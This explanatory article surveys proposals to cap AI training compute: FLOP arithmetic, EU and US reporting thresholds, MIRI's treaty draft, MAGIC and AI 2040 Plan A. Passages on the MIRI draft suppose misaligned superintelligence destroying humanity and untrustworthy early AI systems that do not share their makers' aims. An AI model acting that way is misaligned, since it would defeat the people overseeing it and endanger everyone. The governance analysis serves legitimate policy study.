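# Caps on how much computing power one company or country may use for AI

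## What a compute cap is and what it can limit

A compute cap limits how much computing power a company, a country or anyone at all may hold or use to build artificial intelligence. Researchers, campaign groups and the US government have proposed such limits since 2023. Some would forbid training any AI model above a certain size, while others would ration chips by country or by company.

In the AI field, "compute" is short for computing power. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two senses of the word: the hardware itself, and the amount of calculation a task takes. A cap can limit the hardware someone may own or the amount of calculation they may do with it. People who design caps are most concerned with the calculation done in training, when a developer's machines process an enormous body of data and adjust the model's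 internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs improve.

### Why compute

A government that wanted to restrain AI development could try to restrict data, methods or skilled people instead of compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares these inputs and concludes that compute is the easiest to govern, largely because chips are physical objects. Anyone can easily copy a published algorithm, and the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to one, the RSA encryption method. But a chip that one company is using is not available to another, and whoever has it in their building can disconnect it.

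Chips are also easy to count, and their makers publish how fast they run. Data centres that house large numbers of them are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres in 2023 were in the size class used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year. Most of them probably drew more than 100 megawatts. However, a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show whether the machines inside are training a model or serving web pages.

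The supply chain for advanced AI chips is also concentrated in a few companies. TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), the usual AI chip. These figures date from early 2024 or before, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the concentration could fade. While it lasts, a government with influence over these companies can affect who gets chips.

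Compute caps matter because the compute used to train a model affects what it can do. The evidence for this comes from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between training compute and the error in a model's predictions. The error falls smoothly as compute rises, but practical abilities improve less smoothly. Pistillo and colleagues recount that during the development of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, the smaller versions scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations of training. So more compute reliably gives a better model, but nobody can predict from compute alone which abilities the model will have.

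The link between compute and capability is weak in other ways too. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took very little compute compared with a large language model, and a small model trained on biological or chemical data may be dangerous in its own field. Improving a model after its main training can bring gains that would otherwise have needed 5 to 30 times as much training compute. Better methods also keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, adds that the correlation between capability and the compute used in the main phase of training has weakened. One reason is that newer models, beginning with OpenAI's o1, do better when they spend more compute on each answer, which training totals don't include. The study still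 considers training compute the best proxy for capability that can be measured before a model's release. The Commission's guidelines, as quoted by the law firm Slaughter and May, similarly describe compute as an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but the most suitable one for now.

### Units and the basic formula

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a single multiplication. Training a large model takes so many of them that people write the totals as powers of ten. For example, 10^25 FLOP is a one followed by 25 zeros. FLOP/s, which is easy to confuse with FLOP in print, means operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or a data centre. Pistillo and colleagues compare the FLOP in a training run to the distance a car has travelled, and FLOP/s would then be the car's speed.

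To get from speed to distance one needs the time. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, sets out the calculation:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Speed here means the chip's theoretical peak. No chip sustains that peak, because it spends part of its time waiting for data or for other chips. Utilisation is the fraction of the peak that it achieves. Nvidia's H100, the chip commonly used as a yardstick, has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, or about 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, it does about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so one H100 does about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year.

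That figure makes the large numbers in treaties and laws easier to picture. A training run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 800 H100s for a year, or about 3,200 for three months. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs ten times as many chips.

Someone who knows the model but not the hardware can use a second method. For many large language models, training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. The six represents about two operations per parameter for each token as the data passes forward through the model, and four more as the corrections pass back. The Commission gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. It accepts either method if the company believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%.

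Deciding which operations to count is harder for companies than counting them accurately, and Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard. Most published estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase on general data. EU law, by contrast, counts everything meant to improve the model before release. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates 100 artificial training examples for its own use and keeps the best ten must count the compute behind all 100. It may leave out safety testing, exploratory research that only taught its staff something, and the training of a large "parent" model whose outputs it uses to teach a smaller one (distillation). A developer can therefore honestly report two different totals for the same model, so anyone who drafts a cap in FLOP has to say which one it limits.

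Caps on hardware are usually stated in H100-equivalents. The figure for a stock of mixed chips is their total speed divided by the speed of one H100, so 1,000 chips twice as fast as an H100 count as 2,000 H100-equivalents. The calculation has to specify a numerical precision, because two chips may compare differently at different precisions. The 989 trillion figure above is for 16-bit arithmetic, and an H100 runs about twice as fast on less precise 8-bit numbers. The measure also leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, which large training runs depend on heavily.

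### Caps and reporting thresholds

Several laws set reporting thresholds for compute that look like caps. A developer that exceeds a threshold takes on duties but may still proceed.

The EU's AI Act is the main example in force. Its Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the wider risks it poses, report serious incidents and keep it secure. It may still train and sell the model and start on a bigger one. The Commission can fine a provider that fails in these duties up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it cannot fine a provider just for the size of its model. It has had the power to fine since 2 August 2026, as The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms.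 The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a particular model from the market, but no amount of training compute triggers that order by itself.

The 10^25 threshold is old by the standards of the field, and the Commission can change it without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to spare their own companies the burden. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 tens of models were about to pass the threshold and the Commission had still not committed to updating it. The threshold was still 10^25 on 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

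President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, set a US reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, and a much lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 would have required developers above the threshold to report their training plans, their safety measures, and the results of tests in which people attack the model to find its faults. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as Pistillo and colleagues record, which left the proposed rule's future uncertain.

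The difference between a cap and a reporting threshold matters most where compute is a poor guide to danger. Pistillo and colleagues defend thresholds as a way to pick out models for a closer look, and they want tests of the model itself to follow. If a harmless model crosses a reporting threshold, its developer loses some time and money on tests and paperwork. If the same model would cross a cap, nobody may build it, so it can never be tested and shown to be harmless. Neither rule catches a dangerous model that stays under the line. A cap therefore depends much more on the correlation between compute and capability than a reporting threshold does, and an argument for a reporting threshold does not automatically justify a cap.

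Licensing falls between a threshold that triggers duties and a cap. A US bill of 2024, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, would have required developers of high-compute models to submit a safety plan and obtain a permit before training. Such a rule acts as a demanding threshold if the regulator grants the permit and as a cap if it refuses. Some proposals combine the two, imposing duties above one level of compute and prohibiting training above a higher one. Pistillo and colleagues mention versions in which only a multinational consortium could train models above the higher level.

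### What a cap attaches to

Two caps with the same number can bind very differently, depending on what the number applies to. There are four main possibilities.

- A per-run cap limits the compute that anyone may use to train a single model.
- A per-facility cap limits the computing capacity of one data centre or one connected group of chips.
- A per-entity cap limits all the compute that one company or country holds or uses, across all its runs and buildings.
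- An allocation cap limits the fraction of a company's own compute that it may spend on making models more capable.

A company with 100,000 H100s spread evenly over four sites would do about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. A per-run cap of 10^26 FLOP would let it keep every chip and train a dozen models a year at the limit. It would already comply with a per-facility cap of 25,000 H100-equivalents, and could build a fifth site. A per-entity cap of 50,000 would force it to give up half its chips. An allocation cap of 25% would let it own any number of chips, provided that three-quarters of its compute went to other work, such as answering customers' questions. The dispute over which of these units is best to limit is mainly about how easily a developer could get round each cap.

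### Three aims

Authors who agree on the unit may still want different things from it.

One aim of a compute cap is to prevent AI that is too dangerous for anyone to build. Because this danger does not depend on who builds the system or how far behind others are, the cap should apply to everyone and be set by estimating what a model of a given size could do. Proposals for pacing, which would delay such AI without banning it permanently, are based on the same worry.

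Another aim is to stop one company or country from pulling ahead of the rest. A sensible limit then depends on how much computing power the others have. Sastry and colleagues discuss a similar use of compute policy, spreading AI development across and within countries, but they also warn that badly designed controls could centralise power.

A third aim is to preserve one country's lead. This aim also concerns relative power, but the country that sets the cap applies it only to others. US controls on exporting advanced chips to rival states are the obvious example.

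The same change in circumstances can affect these aims differently. If every AI company doubled its compute overnight, someone who feared dangerous AI, whoever builds it, would think the world had become less safe. Someone who feared domination by a single company would see no change, and an American official concerned about the lead over China would ask only whether the gap had held. If instead all but one of the leading companies went bankrupt and the survivor bought no new chips, its models would be no more dangerous than before, but it would have far more power over everyone else. A fixed ceiling in FLOP would not prevent that gain in power. Equal ceilings don't guarantee equal power either, because a company with better methods gets more out of the same compute.

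The case for exempting a joint international project also depends on the cap's aim. If the aim is to prevent AI that is too dangerous to build, the exemption would allow the project to build it, so defenders have to show that the project would do so more safely or would refrain. If the aim is to stop one actor from pulling ahead, the project itself becomes the strongest actor in the world, and whether the exemption serves that aim depends on who controls the project. If the aim is to preserve a country's lead, a joint project that admits its rivals gives some of that lead away.

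### Proposals by date

Proposals and rules since 2023 that would cap compute, or exempt a joint project from a cap, include:

- October 2023: *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*
- October 2023: *Taking Control*
- October 2024: *A Narrow Path*
- January 2025: *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*
- March 2025: *Keep the Future Human*
- November 2025: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*

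## A halt for everyone: the MIRI treaty draft

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, called in *TIME* magazine for a moratorium on large AI training runs that would be "indefinite and worldwide", according to Data Center Dynamics' *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*. Others were asking for a six-month pause. Yudkowsky also wanted a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, which would fall as training methods improved. He might have allowed an exception for systems trained only on biology problems and never on text from the internet, but he was ready to drop it if it complicated the ban.

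Yudkowsky would exempt no developer because, he argues, nobody knows how to align a superhuman AI, which means getting it to pursue the goals its makers intend. If the makers cannot control it, a responsible government's system is as dangerous as a reckless company's. Nor, in his view, could anyone learn from a first failure, because it would kill everybody. This argument is about the absolute danger of such AI and gives no weight to which developer is ahead. A commenter on *International treaty for global compute caps*, a treaty proposal on an online forum, used the same argument against exempting an international consortium. The commenter argued that the cap exists because people do not know how to build such AI safely, so it does not matter whether the builder is OpenAI, the US military or an international organisation.

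PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, demands a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The group thinks individual countries, especially the United States, should start at once. But it doesn't expect any country or company to hold back for long while competitors continue, so it wants a treaty to make the pause global. The condition about democratic control adds a concern with power that Yudkowsky's argument lacks, since even a perfectly safe system would fail it if only a few people controlled the system.

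In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) set out a ban as a treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. The treaty defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. Scher and colleagues argue that this is already unacceptable, so their case does not depend on certainty that ASI would destroy humanity.

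This weaker premise makes the case easier to accept, but it also weakens the claim that it doesn't matter who the builder is. That claim would hold if every developer were certain to fail, but if the chance of disaster is 10% for companies in a hurry, a patient builder might get it lower. Scher and colleagues partly answer this by comparing AI with other industries, where regulators take strict measures against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. By that standard, a patient builder would have to get the risk down to about 0.1% or less, and they think nobody has the methods to do that.

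### The training limits

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do. Since nobody can reliably predict that before training, they limit training compute instead:

- Anyone may carry out a training run of up to 10^22 FLOP without telling the authorities.
- A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs a report in advance and the approval of inspectors, and the authorities may monitor it.
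- Nobody may carry out a run above 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may carry out a post-training run (further training of a model after its main training) above 10^23 FLOP.

These thresholds are low. An H100 can perform about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP per year, as calculated earlier, so 80 of them would reach the ban threshold in a year, and a single chip would reach the monitoring threshold in about nine months. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and GPT-4 took more than 10^25. The authors set the ban threshold below existing models partly to leave a margin for better training methods.

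The separate limit on post-training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them, so a treaty could not recall those copies. Without a lower limit for post-training, a developer could spend almost 10^24 FLOP improving a large old model. The draft therefore counts any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. The limit applies to each run, and the articles contain no explicit rule for adding successive runs together, so inspectors would have to notice when a developer was improving a model in instalments and refuse approval.

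A developer who wants to train in the monitored band must submit its code and an estimate of the compute, and give supervised access to its data. Inspectors from the United States and China must be present at the site, check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and approve the run in writing. Either country may refuse. Both would have to consent even if a university in Brazil wanted to train the 3.8-billion-parameter model in the European Commission's worked example, which takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

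The treaty's technical body may authorise exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, and some of these may exceed 10^24 FLOP. The exceptions depend on the system's purpose, and no company, army or international laboratory gets one because of who it is.

### Finding and watching the chips

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country must find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents on its territory, bring it into a declared facility and register it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues chose the number to fit the training limits. At 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small unregistered cluster could therefore do training they should have reported,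 but could hardly complete a prohibited run.

Owners could get around this by splitting a large cluster into small ones. The draft therefore treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together over a network, or are in machines connected by links with a combined capacity above 25 gigabits per second.

Under the draft, owners would keep their chips but have to accept monitoring. A large data centre could be monitored where it is, while someone with a few dozen chips would have to send them to a monitored facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments would have to give 14 days' notice before chips move, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certify its destruction.

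The biggest sites are easy to find. One H100 draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, and the power lines that a large data centre needs are visible in satellite images. The paper's timetable covers clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100. It allows two years for the rest, which is hard to reconcile with the 120 days in the treaty text. Moderately sized clusters matter too, because a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

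New chips should be easier to track than old ones. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a work-in-progress draft, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories make nearly all the main processors for AI chips, so inspectors could record everything that leaves them. Under the treaty, a factory that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. Members may normally buy chips from one another, but countries outside the treaty normally get none. Its governing council may also limit yearly production to stop a country from stockpiling chips and then withdrawing.

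Inspectors must then find out what the registered chips are doing. Running a finished model for users (inference) requires much less communication between chips than training does, so slow connections between groups of chips would permit inference while making a large training run impractical. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use, or rerun a sample of the declared work elsewhere and compare the results. If they still can't be confident about what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off. Scher described the research on these methods as early-stage. Progress in training across scattered chips would also make the limit on connections less effective.

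### Why the draft restricts research too

Even a perfectly enforced limit on compute would become less effective if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. In 2023, Yudkowsky proposed lowering the limit repeatedly to compensate. But a cluster limit that started at 16 H100s and fell threefold a year would reach one H100 after about two and a half years. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, published in May 2026, puts an H100 at only three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so after another year or two governments would have to monitor home computers. The authors doubt that this is feasible and think it would be wrong anyway. A single invention can also produce faster progress than the average rate. The transformer, the design behind today's language models,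 delivered roughly two years' worth of progress.

Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, help developers train outside monitored sites, or improve AI chips or their manufacture. The technical body would divide this research into controlled work, which it would monitor, and banned work, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. The authors cite as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it. They acknowledge that this doctrine's constitutionality is unresolved.

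American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in organisations that used to develop AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 research staff, which they think is few enough to track. Still, Scher called the verification of a research ban one of the plan's big question marks. Inspectors would find very little evidence of a few people working on a new idea with ordinary computers. Tracking researchers also only helps while humans do the research. Once AI systems do most of it, inspectors would have to examine what existing models are working on, which is much harder.

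### Who runs it

An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, governs the agreement by consensus. It appoints the head of the Coalition Technical Body, which keeps the chip registers, coordinates monitoring and proposes changes to the limits. In an emergency, the head can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Other countries can join the treaty and may later gain seats on the Council. The paper favors having few decision-makers so that the rules can change quickly, and it holds that no agreement would work without both leading powers. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, could accept inspections without joining the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

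Any member may request a challenge inspection, which requires a country to open a suspected site within 24 hours. But the Council must approve the inspection by consensus, and the draft has no rule requiring a suspected member to stand aside. China or the United States could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, which are meant to keep operating under the treaty, and on whistleblowers, to whom members must offer asylum.

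Members may respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or air strikes on the facilities if there is credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, is trying to build ASI in breach of its limits. The other members agree not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression. A country can leave on 12 months' notice, but in that time it must surrender or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

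*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the treaty, distributes power more widely. It appears on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The training limits are the same, but a new international agency enforces them, under a council of 15 countries that includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. A majority of the council can order an inspection, so a suspected country has no veto. A developer in the monitored band may go ahead if the agency has neither replied nor asked for more time within 30 days. The research restrictions are broader, extending beyond machine learning, the family of methods behind current systems, to all approaches to AI.

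The cluster limit has also varied. Scher gave it as eight H100-equivalents in August 2025, while the If Anyone Builds It draft sets it at 16, which it notes is twice what the book calls clearly safe. MIRI kept the November 2025 numbers in its May 2026 summary. In July, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in conference proceedings, with the same abstract as before.

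### What stays legal, and what the halt costs

People could keep using existing AI models through services such as ChatGPT, and companies could still make and buy chips under supervision. Developers could train small models freely and build specialised systems for medical diagnosis, drug discovery or scientific work. The authors cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made navies scrap dozens of warships, as a precedent for setting limits below what countries already possess. The draft treaty would not, however, require anyone to delete a model.

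The draft lets old models keep running on the assumption that they are safe to run. As of August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think that running existing models could do much to bring about superintelligence. They warn that if developers train a model that could cause a catastrophe, or do a large part of AI research itself, before a treaty takes effect, the treaty will have to control the use of models as well as their training.

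Scher and colleagues concede that a halt would forgo benefits from more capable AI, give up the US lead, and impose costs on industry and financial markets, and that inspections could leak sensitive information. They also accept that a halt creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they think the present course creates more. For an American official who mainly wants to stay ahead of China, losing the lead would be reason enough to refuse. Scher argues that this misjudges what the leader would win, because a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner too, whereas a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over others. That argument works only for someone who already believes that alignment would probably fail, and Scher and colleagues admit that neither the US nor the Chinese government is currently worried enough to agree to a halt.

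### The alternatives they reject

Scher and colleagues name other plans, including government licensing of AI developers, stronger defences against misuse, a race to stay ahead while slowing rivals, and a joint global project that would remove the need to race. They accept none of these as a substitute for a halt, because alignment research is too immature and no regulator or international body knows how to align advanced AI either. They also reject a pause by the United States alone, because they expect a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

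Scher compares waiting until AI becomes dangerous to stop developing it, as some people would, to driving towards a cliff in fog. Nobody knows how capable a model must be before it is too dangerous, and by the time a developer finds out, the model already exists. Waiting also gives countries more time to disperse chips and build secret facilities.

A more technical proposal is to pause briefly and have AI systems solve the alignment problem. The authors doubt that early systems could solve it quickly. More capable ones would have a better chance, but building them would mean taking the risk that the research was supposed to remove. The early systems might also be untrustworthy, and then people would have to get useful work from machines that did not share their aims.

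Scher and colleagues expect at least one new technology to make attack much cheaper than defence, and give biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may get the new tools first.

They do not address the joint project separately. Their general objection is strong against a project that means to build superintelligence as soon as it can, but weaker against one that would use its freedom from competitors to wait. The image of the cliff still applies to a patient project, because if it kept training larger models, it would not know in advance which one would be dangerous. But it could take smaller steps and stop for longer between them, and the authors don't say why that would fail to reduce the risk.

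### How the halt would begin and end

Scher and colleagues sketch one possible path in six stages, because they do not expect governments to adopt the treaty all at once. In the first stage, the United States and China would issue a joint declaration on the responsible use of AI, including a promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would start tracking chips. In the second, they would set up secure lines of communication, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems each year, and notify each other before large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them in the third stage, and the full agreement would take effect in the fourth. The fifth stage is for work on alignment, unemployment, misuse and concentrated power, and in the sixth the world would build superintelligence.

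The halt is meant to end, though perhaps only after decades, and the treaty has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the halt, including a field of alignment research with years of demonstrated success, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution. They therefore do not permanently rule out a joint project, but they would not let it build superintelligence until researchers had shown that they could align it. They leave the details of the conditions open, and because the Council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the halt in place by withholding its agreement.

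## A cap for all but one: exempting a joint international project

Scher and colleagues would let a joint project build superintelligence only at the end of a long halt. Other plans would create the project at the same time as the cap and let it train models that nobody else is allowed to train. Supporters of these plans hope to end the race between companies and countries without giving up the research that might show how to build such AI safely.

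### MAGIC

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed an institution with a worldwide monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Member countries would forbid anyone else to train a model with more than a set amount of compute. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), a paper addressed to that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain, put the limit at 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling MIRI later chose too. Companies working above a lower "danger threshold" would have to show that their systems were safe, under the supervision of MAGIC or a regulator it had certified. MAGIC would not regulate models below that threshold.

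Governments would first enforce the ban through cloud-computing companies, which already keep track of the size of their customers' training runs. Hausenloy and colleagues expect chips to become cheaper and easier to collect, so members would later keep a directory of AI chips. They would also refuse to export chips, or the equipment for making them, to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

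MAGIC's task would be to build powerful AI as safely as possible, however long that took. It would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and redesign them until researchers could understand them and prove them safe. It would make them more capable only after that, and slowly. If the proof failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. According to the paper, safer designs of this kind are possible in theory, but there is little empirical evidence for them.

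The project's site would be one of the most secure places on Earth, built in a neutral location and cut off from the internet. Its scientists would go through background checks, work in separate compartments and risk prison if they leaked secrets. One reason for the secrecy is that safety research can be dangerous. If MAGIC found a way to get the same ability out of a smaller model, someone outside could use the method to make the largest existing models much more capable. MAGIC would therefore vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries.

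Any country could join, perhaps after the United States and China had started the project with a group of supporters. But Hausenloy and colleagues admit that wide membership conflicts with security. As a compromise, they propose that many countries enforce the ban while far fewer people do the research. Members without access to the laboratory would still get a safer world and a share of the benefits. At first the benefits would be scientific results from specialised systems, such as new medicines, which cost almost nothing to pass on. If general-purpose systems later produced great wealth, members would have to divide that too, but the paper gives no formula for doing so.

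### Miotti's treaty has no exemption

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, cites MAGIC as a promising proposal, but the exemption is missing from the treaty's operative articles. These are the main ones:

- Article II forbids the civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. Countries must regulate systems above 10^21 FLOP, which a single H100 could reach in about a month.
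- Article II also bans human-level AI and superintelligence, whatever compute they take.
- Article III has members review the 10^24 limit at least once a year, to keep up with better training methods.
- Article V obliges members to report where their large concentrations of advanced chips are, and to negotiate access for independent inspectors.
- Article VI commits them to negotiate in good faith over an international agency, which would verify compliance, do research on very powerful AI and adjust the limits.

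This treaty is stricter than MIRI's draft in one respect, because it bans possessing and using models above the limit. GPT-4 is above the limit, so its owner would have to switch it off, whereas people could keep using it under MIRI's draft.

The agency's research role is the closest the treaty comes to an exemption. But no article permits the agency to train above the limit, and its host country would have promised to prohibit such training. Under a literal reading of the treaty, the agency would have to study the problem with smaller models. It could then lift the limit if it had "compelling evidence" that human-level AI and superintelligence could be built safely, but the separate ban on human-level AI would remain. Governments that wanted MAGIC would have to add a clause creating it and exempt it from both prohibitions.

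### An allied project

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes restricting access to chips and sets no fixed ceiling in FLOP. He describes four institutions that would support one another. Governments would regulate their own AI companies, and an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would check this regulation. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), would bar countries without certified regulation from importing the most advanced chips. Finally, the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out the largest training runs together.

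Developers who refused oversight could not collect enough chips to compete. Belfield also expects cost to exclude most of them. He thinks training runs could reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, about 10,000 times the compute behind GPT-4, and would then need investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. He accepts that there would be much less reason for his institutions if progress stopped depending on huge concentrations of chips.

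The joint project would start as a pilot, grow gradually and then absorb the remaining projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last. Belfield argues that an allied project would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a technology company or a single state. That may be true, but to China it would look like a large American project with a veto over other countries' chips. The plan does more to secure the allies' relative power than MAGIC, which would be open to China from the start.

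### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It presents its policy recommendation as a year-by-year story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios' *First look*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote it, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a monopoly on AI would be terrible. The plan has no single exempt laboratory, and companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba keep training their own models, but only in data centres that both governments can monitor.

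Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the monitoring would work. Both governments would station inspectors at the few factories that make AI chips and allow sales only to licensed customers. They would find existing chips by looking for large data centres and following sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates they could find 98.5% of them. Owners would move the chips into licensed data centres called whitesites, where each country's auditors could inspect the other's work. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an independent study, also concluded that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

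Companies in the whitesites could train models up to a capability ceiling, which the United States and China would raise together. Everyone could use the resulting models. Other countries would get data centres and a share of the wealth, but little say in the rules. Companies would have to publish their new algorithms, and a body called the Consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use, according to *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the research organisation Forethought. Progress would then come mostly from adding chips, whose total computing power would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.

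In the mid-2030s the two countries would pause AI development once systems were about as capable as the best human experts. They would use very large numbers of these systems for alignment research inside secure data centres. In the story this research succeeds by about 2040, but Kokotajlo says the pause could continue indefinitely if it did not.

The extra chips would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. A country that broke the agreement could let its AI systems rapidly improve their successors, a process known as an intelligence explosion. Forethought calculates that the extra chips would make this process about 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040, based on the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times the compute makes it about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the extra chips might take a couple of weeks in 2033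 and less than a day in 2040.

Under Plan A, the United States and China would each put their data centres within the other's reach as a safeguard. American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, and their chips would stop working unless the other country kept sending a signal. If either country cheated, the other could cut off the signal and destroy the buildings. Both would keep some chips in storage, in roughly the proportions they held before the deal.

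Forethought doubts that a government would carry out this threat. Nuclear deterrence works because neither country wants to provoke retaliation. Here the same fear would discourage the victim from enforcing the deal, since if it destroyed the cheat's data centres, the cheat would destroy its data centres in return. The victim would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. Forethought suggests limiting chips first and allowing methods to improve slowly, because governments could add chips later but would find it very hard to remove them.

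China might refuse to join. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China's leaders could fully understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI that they controlled themselves. Plan A would expose their research and restrict their military, and better monitoring would not change that. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at only 5–20%.

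### Exempting, pooling or setting a higher cap

A full exemption is the easiest arrangement to draft, but it leaves the most to the judgement of whoever runs the project. Miotti would allow MAGIC to develop powerful systems once its researchers and "world leaders" had compelling evidence that they could do so safely. He does not say which leaders, or how they would vote. The researchers who wanted to go ahead would help produce and judge that evidence. MAGIC would also enforce the cap on everyone else, so no outside regulator could overrule it.

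The MAGIC proposals do not explain what happens when a member leaves. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, quotes the default rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties: if a treaty has no provision on withdrawal, a member may not withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies that they did. A powerful country might leave anyway. The remaining members could cut off its supply of chips, but its scientists would still know what they had learned at MAGIC. The threat of prison for leaking secrets would do little to deter them if their own government wanted those secrets.

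Members could instead pool their quotas. This requires a per-entity cap, because countries can't pool limits on single training runs. Suppose a treaty allowed each country 50,000 H100-equivalents and ten members each lent the project a fifth of their quota. The project would have 100,000, twice as many as any one country could hold, and the total allowed worldwide would stay the same.

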